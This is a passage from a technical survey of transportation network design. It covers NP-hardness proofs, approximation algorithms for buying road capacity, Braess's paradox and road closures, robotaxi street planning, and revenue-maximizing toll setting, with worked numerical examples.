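Researchers have worked on this problem since the late 1960s, mostly with methods that carry no guarantee. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) calls the solution methods "almost entirely heuristic in nature" and traces this to a lack of convexity. If we average two building plans, the resulting traffic need not be the average of the two traffic patterns. For example, suppose one unit of traffic can use road A, with travel time r, or road B, with travel time 1 + r, where r is the traffic on that road divided by its capacity. One plan builds one unit of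 capacity on A only, and the other builds one unit on B only, so all the traffic uses the road that is built. The average plan builds half a unit on each road. Travel times are then equal when three quarters of the traffic uses A, whereas the average of the two traffic patterns has half the traffic on A.

### What the planner would do with obedient drivers

Suppose first that the planner can dictate the routes. Take a road with traffic f, capacity z, travel time r and a capacity price of 1. Its total cost is f·r + z, which equals f·(r + 1/r). For each unit of traffic, r is the time spent driving and 1/r is the capacity the planner has to buy. The cost per unit of traffic is lowest at r = 1, where it is 2. It rises to 2.5 at r = 1/2, because the planner buys more capacity, and also at r = 2, because driving takes longer.

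This minimum doesn't depend on f, so doubling the traffic doubles both the capacity needed and the cost. In the relaxed problem, each road therefore has a fixed cost per unit of traffic, however much it carries, and the planner sends each stream along the route with the lowest total cost. This takes one shortest-path calculation per stream.

The same holds for other travel times. If S(r) = α + βr, the best ratio is r = √(ℓ/β) and the cost per unit is α + 2√(βℓ), with congestion and construction each contributing √(βℓ). In general, the best r solves r²·S′(r) = ℓ. Patrice Marcotte found this reduction for convex travel times in 1986, and Gairing, Harks and Klimm extended it to some nonconvex ones in *Complexity and Approximation of the Continuous Network Design Problem* (2017).

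Drivers, however, ignore construction costs. On the road above, the planner counts 2 per unit of traffic, but a driver counts only the travel time of 1. A driver may therefore prefer a route that the planner considers expensive, if the planner has built it for somebody else.

This can't happen when all streams share a destination. The planner can then choose the shortest routes so that they form a tree, in which any two routes that meet stay together from there on. If the planner builds only the tree, each driver has only one route. The relaxed solution is then an equilibrium, and a fast algorithm solves the problem exactly. The same is true for a common origin. With several origins and destinations, roads built for different streams can combine into a shortcut for another stream.

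### A road map that encodes a formula

Gairing and colleagues used such shortcuts to prove that the problem is NP-hard, more than 40 years after research on it began. Their proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a road network. Each condition in the formula, such as "p or q or not s", is called a clause, and the three statements in a clause are its literals.

For each variable, one unit of traffic must cross the map by one of two routes, one for the variable and one for its negation. Each route is a chain of literal roads, one per clause. These roads have travel time r and price 1, so the lowest cost is 2 per unit of traffic.

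Each clause adds another unit of traffic, the clause drivers, who also have two options. They can take their own clause road or a detour over the three literal roads that match the clause. The clause road has travel time 4 + r, and its capacity is so cheap that its full cost is only 4 + ε, for some small ε. This road is better for the planner because the detour's full cost is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. But if all three literal roads exist with r = 1, the detour takes 3 hours and the clause road takes slightly more than 4, so the clause drivers will take the detour.

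Suppose some assignment satisfies the formula. The planner sends each variable's traffic along the false literals and builds nothing on the true ones. Since every clause has a true literal, every detour has a gap, and the clause drivers stay where the planner wants them. The total cost then equals the optimum of the relaxation.

Now suppose that no assignment satisfies the formula. Then there is a clause whose three literal roads all carry at least half a unit of variable traffic. (Otherwise every clause would have a literal with less than half a unit on its road. A literal and its negation share one unit, so they can't both carry less than half, and making all the lightly used literals true would satisfy the formula.) To keep this clause's drivers off the detour, the planner has to slow it from 3 hours to 4. The cheapest way is to give each of the three roads r = 4/3, which costs 4/3 + 3/4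 = 25/12 per unit of traffic instead of 2. The extra cost is at least

3 roads · 1/2 unit · 1/12 = 1/8.

The total cost is even higher if the clause drivers take the detour. So the optimal cost rises by at least 1/8 when the formula has no solution, and a fast exact algorithm for road building would also solve 3-SAT.

All the numbers in this construction are small, so the problem is strongly NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the map and does not depend on long numbers. The knapsack problem, by contrast, is easy when its numbers are small. In an earlier version of the paper, Gairing, Harks and Klimm (2013) called the problem strongly NP-complete, arguing that a list of capacities is a certificate that a computer can check quickly. The journal version claims only hardness. Membership in NP is not obvious, because the best capacities can be irrational. For example, with travel time r and a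 price of 2, the best ratio is √2.

A variant of the construction proves that the problem is APX-hard, even with affine travel times. The total cost in this variant is about 7 per clause, plus 1/4 for each clause that must be left unsatisfied. Berman, Karpinski and Scott had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which almost all clauses can be satisfied at once from formulas in which about one clause in 1,016 must be left unsatisfied. For 1,016 clauses, the costs in these two cases are 7,112 and 7,112.25. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee a ratio below about 1.000035, though an error of that size would hardly matter to a planner.

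### Slowing each road until drivers comply

Marcotte also proposed repairing the relaxed solution with a method that Gairing and colleagues call BringToEquilibrium. It keeps the planner's routes and reduces capacities until drivers choose those routes themselves. The planner's routes are the cheapest when each road is counted at its full cost, including construction, so they are also the fastest if every road's travel time equals that cost.

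On a road with travel time r and price 1, the full cost is 2 but the travel time is only 1. Halving the capacity doubles r, which raises the travel time to the required 2 and cuts the construction cost from 1 to 1/2. The total per unit of traffic rises from 1 + 1 = 2 to 2 + 1/2 = 2.5, a factor of 5/4.

Halving the capacity works for every affine travel time α + βr. The congestion part doubles, the construction cost halves, and the fixed part α stays the same, so the total grows by at most a quarter. Since the optimum of the relaxed problem is no higher than that of the original, halving the relaxed solution's capacities gives a 5/4-approximation algorithm.

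The extra delay discourages drivers as a toll would, but it wastes their time. On the example road, a toll of 1 would also make drivers count 2 for using the road, and the revenue would exactly cover the cost of construction. The planner in this problem cannot charge tolls and can only discourage drivers by making them wait.

BringToEquilibrium often slows drivers more than necessary. In the unsatisfied clause above, travel times of 4/3 were enough to stop the detour, but this method raises them to 2. If the map has just one road, drivers have no alternative and the relaxed solution is already optimal, yet the method still halves the capacity. Checking for that case first would not improve the guarantee, because a single place elsewhere on a large map where drivers would switch routes would trigger the cuts everywhere.

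For travel times that aren't affine, the guarantee depends on a number called μ. It is the largest possible value of

γ·(1 − S(γr)/S(r))

over all permitted functions S, all ratios r, and all γ between 0 and 1. To picture it, draw the graph of S from 0 to r and put a box around it with width r and height S(r). Then μ is the largest share of such a box that a rectangle lying above the curve can fill. If S is the straight line S(r) = r, the expression is γ·(1 − γ), which is at most 1/4. A curve that stays flat and then shoots up leaves room for a bigger rectangle.

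Gairing and colleagues proved that BringToEquilibrium has a ratio of at most 1 + μ. Earlier work by Roughgarden and by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses had shown that the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − μ). When μ = 1/4, this bound is 4/3, and the 1/4 in the short proof of the 4/3 bound is this value of μ. A planner could therefore build the relaxed capacities, let drivers choose their own routes, and be guaranteed a ratio of at most 1/(1 − μ). BringToEquilibrium has a better guarantee whenever μ is positive, because (1 + μ)·(1 − μ) is less than 1.

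### One factor for all roads

Gairing and colleagues added a second repair, ScaleUniformly, which multiplies every capacity in the relaxed solution by the same factor λ. The drivers then settle into the resulting equilibrium, where their routes may be quite different from those in the relaxed solution.

Let p be the share of travel time in the relaxed cost, so that construction has the share 1 − p. After scaling, construction costs exactly λ·(1 − p) of the old total. An argument much like the proof of the 4/3 bound shows that travel time is at most p/(1 − μ/λ) of it. The sum of the two is smallest at

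λ = μ + √(μ·p/(1 − p)).

With affine travel times and p = 1/2, this gives λ = 3/4. Construction then costs 0.375 and travel at most 0.75, for a total of at most 1.125 times the relaxed optimum. With p = 0.8, λ = 1.25 and the bound is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Gairing and colleagues describe the step as a reduction in capacity, but their formula increases capacity when travel time dominates. The worst case over all p is 1 + μ, the same as for BringToEquilibrium.

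But the two worst cases occur at different values of p. BringToEquilibrium adds as much delay as construction used to cost and, for affine travel times, saves half of the construction cost. Its loss is therefore at most half of 1 − p, which is small when construction is a minor item. ScaleUniformly does well when construction is a major item, since it can save money there. For affine travel times the guarantees are:

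| Share of travel time, p | BringToEquilibrium | ScaleUniformly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.250 | 1.125 |
| 0.6 | 1.200 | 1.190 |
| 0.7 | 1.150 | 1.233 |
| 0.8 | 1.100 | 1.250 |
| 0.9 | 1.050 | 1.225 |

The two columns cross at p = 25/41, where both guarantees are 49/41, or about 1.195. A planner who takes the better of the two solutions never does worse than that. Solving the relaxation gives p, so the planner needs to run only one of the algorithms, ScaleUniformly if p is below 25/41 and BringToEquilibrium if it is above.

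For arbitrary convex travel times μ can be as large as 1. The guarantees then cross at p = 1/5, and the better of the two has a ratio of at most 9/5. Polynomials lie in between:

| Travel times | Keep the relaxed capacities | Either repair alone | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 1.333 | 1.25 | 1.195 |
| Degree 2 | 1.626 | 1.385 | 1.300 |
| Degree 3 | 1.896 | 1.472 | 1.369 |
| Degree 4 | 2.151 | 1.535 | 1.418 |
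| Any convex function | no bound | 2 | 1.8 |

The Bureau of Public Roads formula has degree 4, so its ratio is 1.418. Even in the affine case, the gap between the guarantee of 1.195 and the hardness bound of 1.000035 is wide. All these guarantees are relative to the relaxed optimum, so the algorithms may do better than the ratios in the table.

### When the budget is fixed

Most road authorities have existing roads and a fixed budget, and they want to reduce travel time as much as the budget allows, rather than build a network from scratch or trade off spending against travel time. *The Network Improvement Problem for Equilibrium Routing* (Bhaskar, Ligett and Schulman, 2018) studies this version of the problem. Each road already has some capacity, possibly zero, and the planner can add more at a price that varies by road.

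If the planner dictates the routes, the problem is convex and a computer can solve it quickly. Both repairs are less attractive here, because they work partly by saving money on smaller roads and the objective doesn't count unspent money. That leaves the simple method of making the investments that solve this relaxed problem and letting drivers choose their own routes. The price of anarchy bounds the resulting loss, so the approximation ratio is 4/3 for affine travel times and grows in proportion to d/log d for polynomials of degree d.

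For affine travel times, no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio better than 4/3 unless P = NP. Bhaskar and colleagues proved this by adapting Roughgarden's argument about removing whole roads. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a map of one-way streets contains two routes with no junction in common, one from a first starting point to a first destination and the other from a second starting point to a second destination.

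They then give the planner unlimited money to build these streets and send one unit of traffic across the map. Four approach roads connect the map to a common origin and a common destination:

| Route | Road into the map | Road out of the map |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | x hours |
| Second | x hours | 1 hour |

Here x is the traffic on the road. The planner can't improve the x-hour roads, and the 1-hour roads take 1 hour once the planner widens them.

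If two separate routes exist, the planner builds only those. Half the drivers take each, and everybody arrives after 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 hours. If the routes have to share a junction, drivers can switch routes there and use both x-hour roads. Everybody does so, which means each of these roads takes a full hour and the journey takes 2 hours. Building only one route also gives a journey of 2 hours. An algorithm with an approximation ratio below 2/1.5 = 4/3 could therefore distinguish the two cases. The difficulty comes only from having to avoid building a junction that drivers would misuse, not from money.

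This proof needs only one origin and one destination, a case that is easy when the planner starts with no existing roads and the objective includes the cost of capacity. In their 2013 version, Gairing and colleagues obtained the same 4/3 bound by capping spending on individual roads. They left open whether the bound holds when the planner starts with no existing roads and has only an overall budget. The proof by Bhaskar and colleagues doesn't answer this question because it relies on existing roads that the planner can't improve.

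The problem is easier when several roads with affine travel times run side by side between two towns. An optimal plan then spends the whole budget on one road, so the planner only has to try each road in turn. Suppose that 3 units of traffic choose between road A, which takes f/z hours, and road B, which takes 1 + f/z hours, where f is the traffic on the road and z is its capacity. If each road has a capacity of 1, both take 2 hours. The budget buys 1 extra unit of capacity on A or 2 on B. Spending it all on A cuts the journey to 1.33 hours, spending it all on B cuts it to 1.5, and splitting it evenly cuts it to 1.43.

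If each route is a chain of several roads, the planner may have to split the budget among roads. Journey time is not generally a convex function of spending, even when the routes are single parallel roads. But Bhaskar and colleagues show that any plan satisfying the first-order conditions is optimal, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one.

The problem becomes hard again when pairs of parallel roads are joined in series, so that drivers choose between two roads, then between two more, and so on. The proof is a reduction from the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each pair of roads corresponds to one number and has two especially efficient levels of spending, which differ by that number. The budget equals the cost of the lower level on every pair plus half the sum of the list. The planner can reach the best conceivable travel time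 only by choosing the higher level for pairs whose numbers add up to exactly half the sum.

This proof relies on large numbers, so the problem is only weakly NP-hard, and an FPTAS exists for all series-parallel networks, which are built from single roads by joining pieces end to end or side by side. The algorithm divides both budget and traffic into small equal units. It then works upward from single roads to larger pieces, recording the best result for every amount of budget and traffic. The traffic pattern it finds is usually not an equilibrium. But in a series-parallel network, the equilibrium makes the longest journey as short as possible, so when drivers choose their own routes, their longest journey is no longer than in the computed pattern.

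### Robotaxis that go where they are told

A company that runs driverless taxis can actually dictate its cars' routes. Li and Zardini (2026), in *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, consider an operator who has to equip streets before its cars can use them. The operator chooses the streets and assigns every car its route, so there is no equilibrium constraint and the problem has a single level. It is still a mixed-integer program, because the operator either equips a street or doesn't.

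The operator maximizes profit with a limited infrastructure budget and a limited number of vehicle-hours, and no passenger's trip may take too long. The number of possible routes is astronomical, so Li and Zardini use column generation, which adds routes only when they are useful:

1. Allow streets to be partly equipped, and solve the resulting linear program with a small set of routes.
2. Read off the program's dual prices, which give the value of a little more capacity on each street and of one more vehicle-hour.
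3. For each origin and destination, look for the route with the highest profit after paying these prices. This is a shortest-path problem with a time limit.
4. Add the routes that would raise the total profit and return to step 1. If there are none, go on.
5. Require each street to be fully equipped or not at all, and solve once more with the routes found so far.

When the loop ends, the linear program's profit is an upper bound on the profit of any plan. The operator can therefore calculate how far the final plan's profit could be from the optimum, even though the method isn't guaranteed to find the optimum.

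Li and Zardini tested the method on Manhattan, with about 4,300 junctions, 7,000 street segments and 200,000 taxi trips a day. They planned separately for each of the 31 days of May 2024, with a budget of $600,000 and 16,000 vehicle-hours. Every run finished within 25 minutes, and the profit was within one part in a million of the upper bound. More than 90 percent of the streets that appeared in any plan appeared in over 25 of the 31 plans, so an operator could equip one set of streets and keep using it as demand fluctuates.

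The model treats travel times as fixed and leaves out the trips that empty cars make to reach their next passengers. These simplifications are reasonable for a small fleet. A fleet large enough to slow other traffic would cause human drivers to change their routes, so the operator would again need an equilibrium constraint to predict its own travel times.

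## Closing roads to speed up traffic

A planner with no money for new roads can still close existing ones. In some networks this makes every journey faster, an effect called Braess's paradox after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who discovered it in 1968. Choosing the best set of roads to close is called the discrete network design problem, because each road is either open or closed. It is harder to approximate than the problem of buying capacity by the unit, where, as Gairing and colleagues point out, a ratio of 9/5 is possible for all convex travel times.

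### Braess's paradox

One unit of traffic travels from an origin to a destination through either junction V or junction W. In the table, x is the traffic on the given road.

| Road | Travel time in hours |
|---|---|
| Origin to V | x |
| V to destination | 1 |
| Origin to W | 1 |
| W to destination | x |

Both routes take 1 + x hours, so half the drivers take each and everybody arrives after 3/2 hours.

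Now the planner opens a shortcut from V to W that takes no time. Drivers can go from the origin to V, across to W and on to the destination, which avoids both 1-hour roads. Since the x-hour roads never take more than an hour, the new route is never slower than the old ones, and it is faster as long as anybody still uses an old one. Everybody therefore switches. Each x-hour road then carries all the traffic, and the journey takes 2 hours. Nobody gains by switching back, because the old routes also take 2 hours.

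Closing the shortcut saves every driver half an hour. The average journey falls to 3/2 hours, the lowest the planner could achieve even by dictating routes, so no toll could do better. On the two parallel roads in the first example of a toll, the journey still takes everybody 1 hour if either road is closed. The price of anarchy is 4/3 in both networks, so the planner can't use it to determine whether closing a road will help.

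Whether the shortcut helps also depends on the amount of traffic, so the same road can be useful at night and harmful in the rush hour. With r units of traffic, the journey takes 1 + r/2 hours without the shortcut. With it, the journey takes 2r hours if r is at most 1, and 2 hours if r is between 1 and 2. The shortcut therefore helps when r is below 2/3 and does harm when r is between 2/3 and 2, while above 2 nobody uses it.

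### Why closing nothing is hard to beat

Suppose all drivers share an origin and a destination, so that at equilibrium they all have the same journey time. The planner's problem is then:

choose a subnetwork H to minimize L(H), the journey time at the Wardrop equilibrium in H.

Keeping a road open costs nothing. The planner can compute L(H) quickly for any H by minimizing Beckmann's potential, but a network with 50 roads has about 10¹⁵ subnetworks, too many to check them all. Testing the roads one at a time can miss an improvement. If two identical shortcuts run from V to W, closing one leaves the journey at 2 hours, but closing both cuts it to 3/2 hours.

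For affine travel times, leaving every road open has an approximation ratio of at most 4/3, for the same reason as charging no tolls. The planner could also dictate the best subnetwork's traffic pattern in the full network.

Roughgarden (2002), in *Selfish Routing*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm has a better ratio unless P = NP. Bhaskar and colleagues later adapted his proof to road improvements. In Roughgarden's version, the planner closes streets instead of choosing which to build, and the best journey again takes 1.5 hours if the map contains two separate routes and 2 hours if it doesn't. So, unless P = NP, a fast algorithm that studies the whole map can't give a better worst-case guarantee than a planner who ignores the map.

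### Steeper travel times

If travel times can be any continuous functions that never fall as traffic rises, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even on two parallel roads, so the argument for 4/3 gives no bound here. But a planner who can only close roads can't dictate routes, and must choose among the equilibria of subnetworks. Closing nothing gives an equilibrium travel time at most n/2 (rounded down) times that of the best subnetwork, where n is the number of junctions, including the origin and destination.

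Roughgarden constructed networks that reach this ratio. The one with six junctions carries two units of traffic:

| Roads | Hours at traffic 2/3 | Hours at traffic 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin to V₁; W₂ to destination | 0 | 2 |
| Origin to V₂; W₁ to destination | 0 | 1 |
| V₁ to destination; V₂ to W₁; origin to W₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcuts V₁ to W₁ and V₂ to W₂ | 0 | 0 |

With every road open, one unit of traffic goes through V₁ and W₁ and the other through V₂ and W₂. Both journeys take 3 hours, as would every alternative. If the planner closes the two shortcuts, three routes remain, each with a single 1-hour road. The traffic splits evenly, with 2/3 of a unit on each route. That is the most a steep road can carry while still taking no time, so every journey takes 1 hour. Larger networks of the same kind, which Roughgarden calls Braess graphs, have k shortcuts and 2k + 2 junctions, and closing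 all the shortcuts reduces the journey time from k + 1 hours to 1.

The proof that closing nothing is never worse than n/2 compares the equilibrium of the full network with that of the best subnetwork, where the journey takes L hours:

1. Line up the junctions by their driving time from the origin in the full network.
2. Call a road light if drivers use it in the best subnetwork and it carries no more traffic in the full network than it does there. A chain of light roads takes at most L hours in the best subnetwork, and so at most L hours in the full one.
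3. Cut the line between any two neighbouring junctions. The same total traffic has to cross the cut in both networks, so at least one light road crosses it.
4. From any place in the line, there is therefore a chain of light roads that starts there or earlier and ends at least two places further on. (If one light road reaches only the next junction, the light road across the following cut either continues from it or jumps over it.)

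Every two places in the line thus add at most L hours, and the whole line adds at most n/2 times L.

No polynomial-time algorithm does better unless P = NP. To prove this, Roughgarden replaced each shortcut in a Braess graph with a bundle of parallel roads whose travel times rise so steeply that each road has, in effect, a fixed capacity. The capacities are the numbers in a list to be divided into two groups with equal sums. The planner has to keep exactly half the capacity of every bundle open. If more stays open, drivers misuse the bundle as a shortcut, and if less stays open, some road exceeds its capacity. In both cases the journey takes at least n/2 hours, compared with 1 hour for an exact split. Even without parallel roads, Roughgarden rules out any ratio that grows like n to a fixed power below 1.

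Polynomial travel times of degree p lie in between. The approximation ratio of closing no roads grows like p/log p, and Roughgarden showed that fast algorithms can improve on it by at most a constant factor. For degree 4, the price of anarchy implies that the travel time with all roads open is at most 2.151 times that of the best subnetwork.

With a single origin and destination, closing k roads can shorten the journey by a factor of at most k + 1. This limit does not hold with two origin–destination pairs. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) describes a family of networks in which two groups of drivers have journeys of 0 and 1 hours until the planner opens one more road. The journey times in hours then become roughly two successive Fibonacci numbers. The position of these numbers in the sequence grows in proportion to the size of the network, so the journey times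 grow exponentially with network size.

### Detecting the paradox

Roughgarden's proofs also show that even a severe paradox is hard to detect. Even if a planner knows that a network with affine travel times either has no harmful roads or is one where closing the right roads would cut journey times by a quarter, it is NP-hard to determine which. With general travel times, the problem is still NP-hard when the right closures would make journeys n/2 times faster.

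The layout of the roads only partly determines whether the paradox occurs. Series-parallel networks never suffer from it. Any other network contains Braess's four-junction pattern, and *Braess's Paradox in Expanders* notes that some choice of travel times will then produce the paradox. But a planner has to take the travel times as they are, so finding the pattern doesn't show that the paradox occurs on the actual roads.

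Fotakis, Kaporis and colleagues (2012), in *On the Hardness of Network Design for Bottleneck Routing Games*, report a more useful exception. If travel times are affine and all but a constant number of them strictly rise with traffic, a fast algorithm can decide whether closing roads would achieve the lowest total time the planner could get by dictating routes. When all of them strictly rise, there is only one ideal traffic pattern, so the planner can compute it, close every road it doesn't use, and check whether drivers would follow it. The test doesn't cover Roughgarden's hard maps, because their streets take no time however many people use them. Real streets slow down with traffic, so this case is more relevant to a road authority than the worst-case hardness result. However, the test only detects closures that achieve the lowest possible total time, so a network that fails it may still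 have closures that help.

### When the slowest road sets the delay

In communication networks, the slowest link on a route often matters more than the total delay. Fotakis and colleagues therefore study agents who care only about the slowest road on their route, and a planner who wants to minimize the longest delay on any road in use.

In another version of Braess's four-junction network, every road takes x hours, including the shortcut. If all the traffic goes through V and then W, the delay is 1. This is an equilibrium because each of the other routes also contains a fully loaded road, so no driver gains by switching. If the traffic splits evenly between the two original routes, the delay is 1/2, and this is also an equilibrium with the shortcut open. In such games some equilibrium is always ideal, so an optimistic planner has no reason to close any road. A pessimistic planner closes the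 shortcut so that only the good equilibrium remains.

The pessimistic problem is very hard to approximate, even if every travel time is proportional to traffic. Fotakis and colleagues first build a network around the problem of the two separate routes. With r units of traffic, the right closures guarantee a delay of r/4 if the routes exist. If they don't, the worst equilibrium has a delay of at least r/3 whatever the planner closes, so the gap is 4/3. Replacing eight of the roads with copies of the whole network raises the gap to 16/9. Repeating this step makes the gap grow like n^0.121, where n is the number of junctions, which is about 5 for a million junctions. When delays add up along a route instead, the barrier for affine travel times stays at 4/3 for networks of any size.

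A further difficulty for the planner is that Fotakis and colleagues know of no fast way to compute the worst equilibrium of even one given subnetwork. But the bad equilibria depend on rather careless agents. In the example, everyone takes a fully loaded road to V and continues from there to W, although the direct road to W is empty. If agents also take the least congested way to every junction they pass through, every equilibrium is ideal and the planner has no reason to close any roads.

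### Sampling a few routes

These barriers all concern polynomial-time algorithms that must work on every network. *Efficient methods for selfish network design* (Fotakis, Kaporis and Spirakis, 2009) instead gives a method suited to networks whose routes are short and not too many. The method relies on a lemma by Ingo Althöfer, which shows that a small sample of routes can approximate any traffic pattern.

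Suppose one unit of traffic is spread over thousands of routes. Draw k of them at random, with each route's probability equal to its share of the traffic, and send 1/k of the traffic down each route drawn. On any one road, the chance that the traffic changes by more than δ is at most 2e^(−2kδ²). With m roads, the chance that this happens on at least one of them is at most 2me^(−2kδ²), which is below 1 once k exceeds ln(2m)/(2δ²). Some set of k draws must therefore keep the traffic on every road within δ of its original level. For 1,000 roads and δ = 0.1, 381 draws are enough, however many routes there are.

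The planner doesn't know the equilibrium of the best subnetwork and so can't draw from it. But an algorithm can try every possible sample:

1. List every combination of k routes, allowing repeats.
2. For each combination, close all the roads it doesn't use and compute the travel times.
3. Discard the combination if any of its routes is slower than the fastest open route by more than a small tolerance.
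4. Return the remaining combination with the shortest journey.

One of the combinations imitates the equilibrium of the best subnetwork, so the result is at most slightly slower.

For affine travel times and a constant amount of traffic, the algorithm finds a subnetwork within ε hours of the best one, for any fixed ε above zero. Fotakis and colleagues describe its running time as subexponential if the number of routes is polynomial in the size of the network and their length is at most a power of the logarithm of that size. The length matters because small errors in traffic add up along a route, so longer routes need a larger k. The number of routes matters because there can be as many combinations as that number to the power k.

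The method also extends to the case where a route's delay is set by its slowest road. The running time is then roughly the number of routes raised to the power (log m)/ε², and the error is again proportional to ε. Travel times must change continuously with traffic, and every road in use in the best subnetwork's worst equilibrium must carry a non-negligible amount of traffic.

None of this is practical yet. With 1,000 roads, 1,000 routes and k = 381, there are more than 10³⁵⁰ combinations to check, while trying every subnetwork would take about 10³⁰¹ steps. The method is faster than brute force only on larger networks, where neither is feasible. For certain random networks, Kaporis and Fotakis first simplify the problem by connecting the neighbours of the origin and the destination directly with roads that take no time to travel. The resulting scheme can run in polynomial time if the network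 is sparse and the traffic is light.

### From an approximate equilibrium to an exact one

The sampling algorithm returns a set of closures and an approximate equilibrium, but the drivers may settle into the exact one. In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) worked out how much the total travel time can differ between the two. They defined an approximate equilibrium as a traffic pattern in which every driver's route takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest route.

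Their example joins ten copies of the two-road network end to end. At the exact equilibrium, everybody takes the x-hour road at every stage, and the journey takes 10 hours. If the drivers instead split into ten equal groups, and each group takes the 1-hour road at a different stage, every x-hour road carries 0.9 units and each driver needs 9 · 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. The fastest route takes 9 hours. Each driver's time is therefore within about 1 percent of the fastest, but 9 percent shorter than at the exact equilibrium.

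At this tolerance, exactly ε = 1/90, no network with affine travel times allows a bigger reduction. To see why, choose units so that the exact equilibrium's total time is 1. Let τ be the amount by which this total would fall if the drivers kept their routes but the travel times were those of the approximate equilibrium.

1. Let R be the extra time the approximate pattern takes compared with the exact one, when both have the approximate pattern's travel times. Its total is then 1 − τ + R.
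2. Since every driver is nearly on a fastest route, R is at most ε·(1 − τ).
3. Since the other pattern is an exact equilibrium and travel times are affine, R is at least τ².
4. So τ² ≤ ε·(1 − τ), which for ε = 1/90 means τ ≤ 1/10. The total is at least 1 − τ + τ² = 0.91.

For small ε, the largest possible change in either direction is about √ε with affine travel times and about √(dε) with polynomials of degree d. A tolerance of 1 percent can therefore allow a difference of almost 9 percent with affine travel times and about 17 percent with polynomials of degree 4.

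Once the algorithm has chosen the closures, the planner can compute the exact equilibrium, but the guarantee may be much weaker for that equilibrium. With affine travel times, keeping the difference to 1 percent requires a tolerance ε of about 0.01 percent. Since the number of draws k grows like 1/ε², this takes 10,000 times as many draws as a tolerance of 1 percent.

Short routes don't remove this sensitivity. Cheng and Jiang found changes of order √ε on Braess graphs, where no route has more than three roads. On series-parallel networks whose routes have at most h roads, the total can fall by a share of only about hε and rise by at most ε. However, a planner never has a reason to close a road on those networks.

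## Setting tolls to raise revenue

In the network pricing problem, the planner is a company that owns some of the roads in a network and sets a toll on each of them to raise revenue. The company cares about drivers' delays only insofar as they affect what drivers will pay. Once the tolls are set, every driver takes the route with the lowest total of travel cost and tolls.

The classic version has no congestion, so each road has a fixed travel cost and drivers don't affect one another. The planner's problem is:

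choose tolls t ≥ 0 to maximize the tolls that drivers pay, where each driver takes a cheapest route given t.

Every driver needs at least one toll-free route, since otherwise the planner could charge any amount. When routes tie, drivers are assumed to choose the one the planner prefers. This optimistic assumption is harmless here because the planner can always make that route a cent cheaper.

### Why revenue jumps

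Suppose the planner owns one bridge, and three drivers would pay at most 6, 3 and 2 to avoid the free way round.

| Toll | Drivers who pay | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2.01 | 2 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3.01 | 1 | 3.01 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 6.01 | 0 | 0 |

Revenue rises with the toll until a driver switches to the free route, then drops suddenly. A planner who adjusts the toll in small steps will stop at the nearest peak, which may not be the highest. The planner can easily try every peak for one bridge, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of toll roads.

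The three drivers would pay 11 in total, but no single toll earns more than 6. The ratio is 11/6 = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, and no other three drivers could make it worse. To see why, let R be the highest revenue from a single toll. The driver with the j-th highest limit can't be willing to pay more than R/j, because a toll at that limit would collect it from j drivers. The limits of k drivers therefore add up to at most R times

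H_k = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k.

This sum, called a harmonic number, grows like the natural logarithm of k. It is about 2.9 for 10 drivers and 14.4 for a million.

### One driver and several toll roads

A single driver can already make the problem hard. Roch, Marcotte and Savard, in *An approximation algorithm for Stackelberg network pricing*, work through an example with four toll roads, A, B, C and D, which the driver meets one after another. Driving on them costs nothing apart from the tolls. There are also four free roads:

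| Free road | Toll roads it avoids | Travel cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1 |
| Second | A, B, C | 3 |
| Third | C, D | 1 |
| Fourth | A, B, C, D | 10 |

If the planner wants the driver to use all four toll roads, the total toll a detour avoids must not exceed the cost of that detour. The toll on A can therefore be at most 1, the tolls on A, B and C can total at most 3, those on C and D at most 1, and all four at most 10. The most the planner can collect is 4, for example with tolls of 1, 2, 0 and 1 on A, B, C and D.

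The planner earns more by setting the tolls on C and D so high that the driver avoids them. The driver then uses A and B, followed by the third free road. That road costs 1, so the tolls can total up to 9 before the fourth free road becomes cheaper. Tolls of 1 on A and 8 on B collect the full 9, which is the optimum.

Once the planner has picked the driver's route, finding the best tolls is easy. Roch and colleagues show that the planner can go along the route and set each toll as high as possible without making the driver prefer a detour. Picking the route is hard because the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Similarly, a linear two-level program becomes easy once the follower's basis is fixed.

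*Solving Stackelberg Vertex Cover on trees using split and join* (Scheder and Tantow, 2026) cites a result by Böhnlein, Kratsch and Schaudt which implies that, for one driver, an exact algorithm's running time need be exponential only in the number of toll roads, not in the size of the map. A planner with ten toll roads on a huge map may therefore be able to compute the best tolls exactly.

### Splitting a route in two

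With many toll roads, the planner has to use an approximation. In the example, the driver's trip costs 10 if all tolls are infinite and 0 if all tolls are zero. No tolls can earn more than the difference between these costs, because the driver can always make the trip for 10 without paying a toll. Roch and colleagues use this difference as their relaxation. If the driver takes a particular route, the revenue is at most 10 minus that route's travel cost.

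Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the cheapest route at zero tolls and find its best tolls. In the example, this route uses all four toll roads and earns 4.
2. Find a chain of detours that together account for this revenue. Here they are the second and third free roads, whose limits of 3 and 1 add up to 4.
3. Form two new routes. One takes the first, third, fifth and so on of these detours, and the other takes the second, fourth and so on. Here one new route takes the second free road and then D, and the other takes A and B and then the third free road.
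4. Treat each new route in the same way, and stop splitting a route when its revenue reaches its bound. Return the best tolls found.

In the example, the new routes earn 7 and 9, which are also their bounds, so the algorithm returns the optimum of 9.

The method works because tolls are low only when there are cheap detours, which make good new routes. If a route has bound B and yields revenue V, the bounds of the two new routes add up to 2B − V. In the example, B = 10 and V = 4, so the new bounds, 7 and 9, add up to 16.

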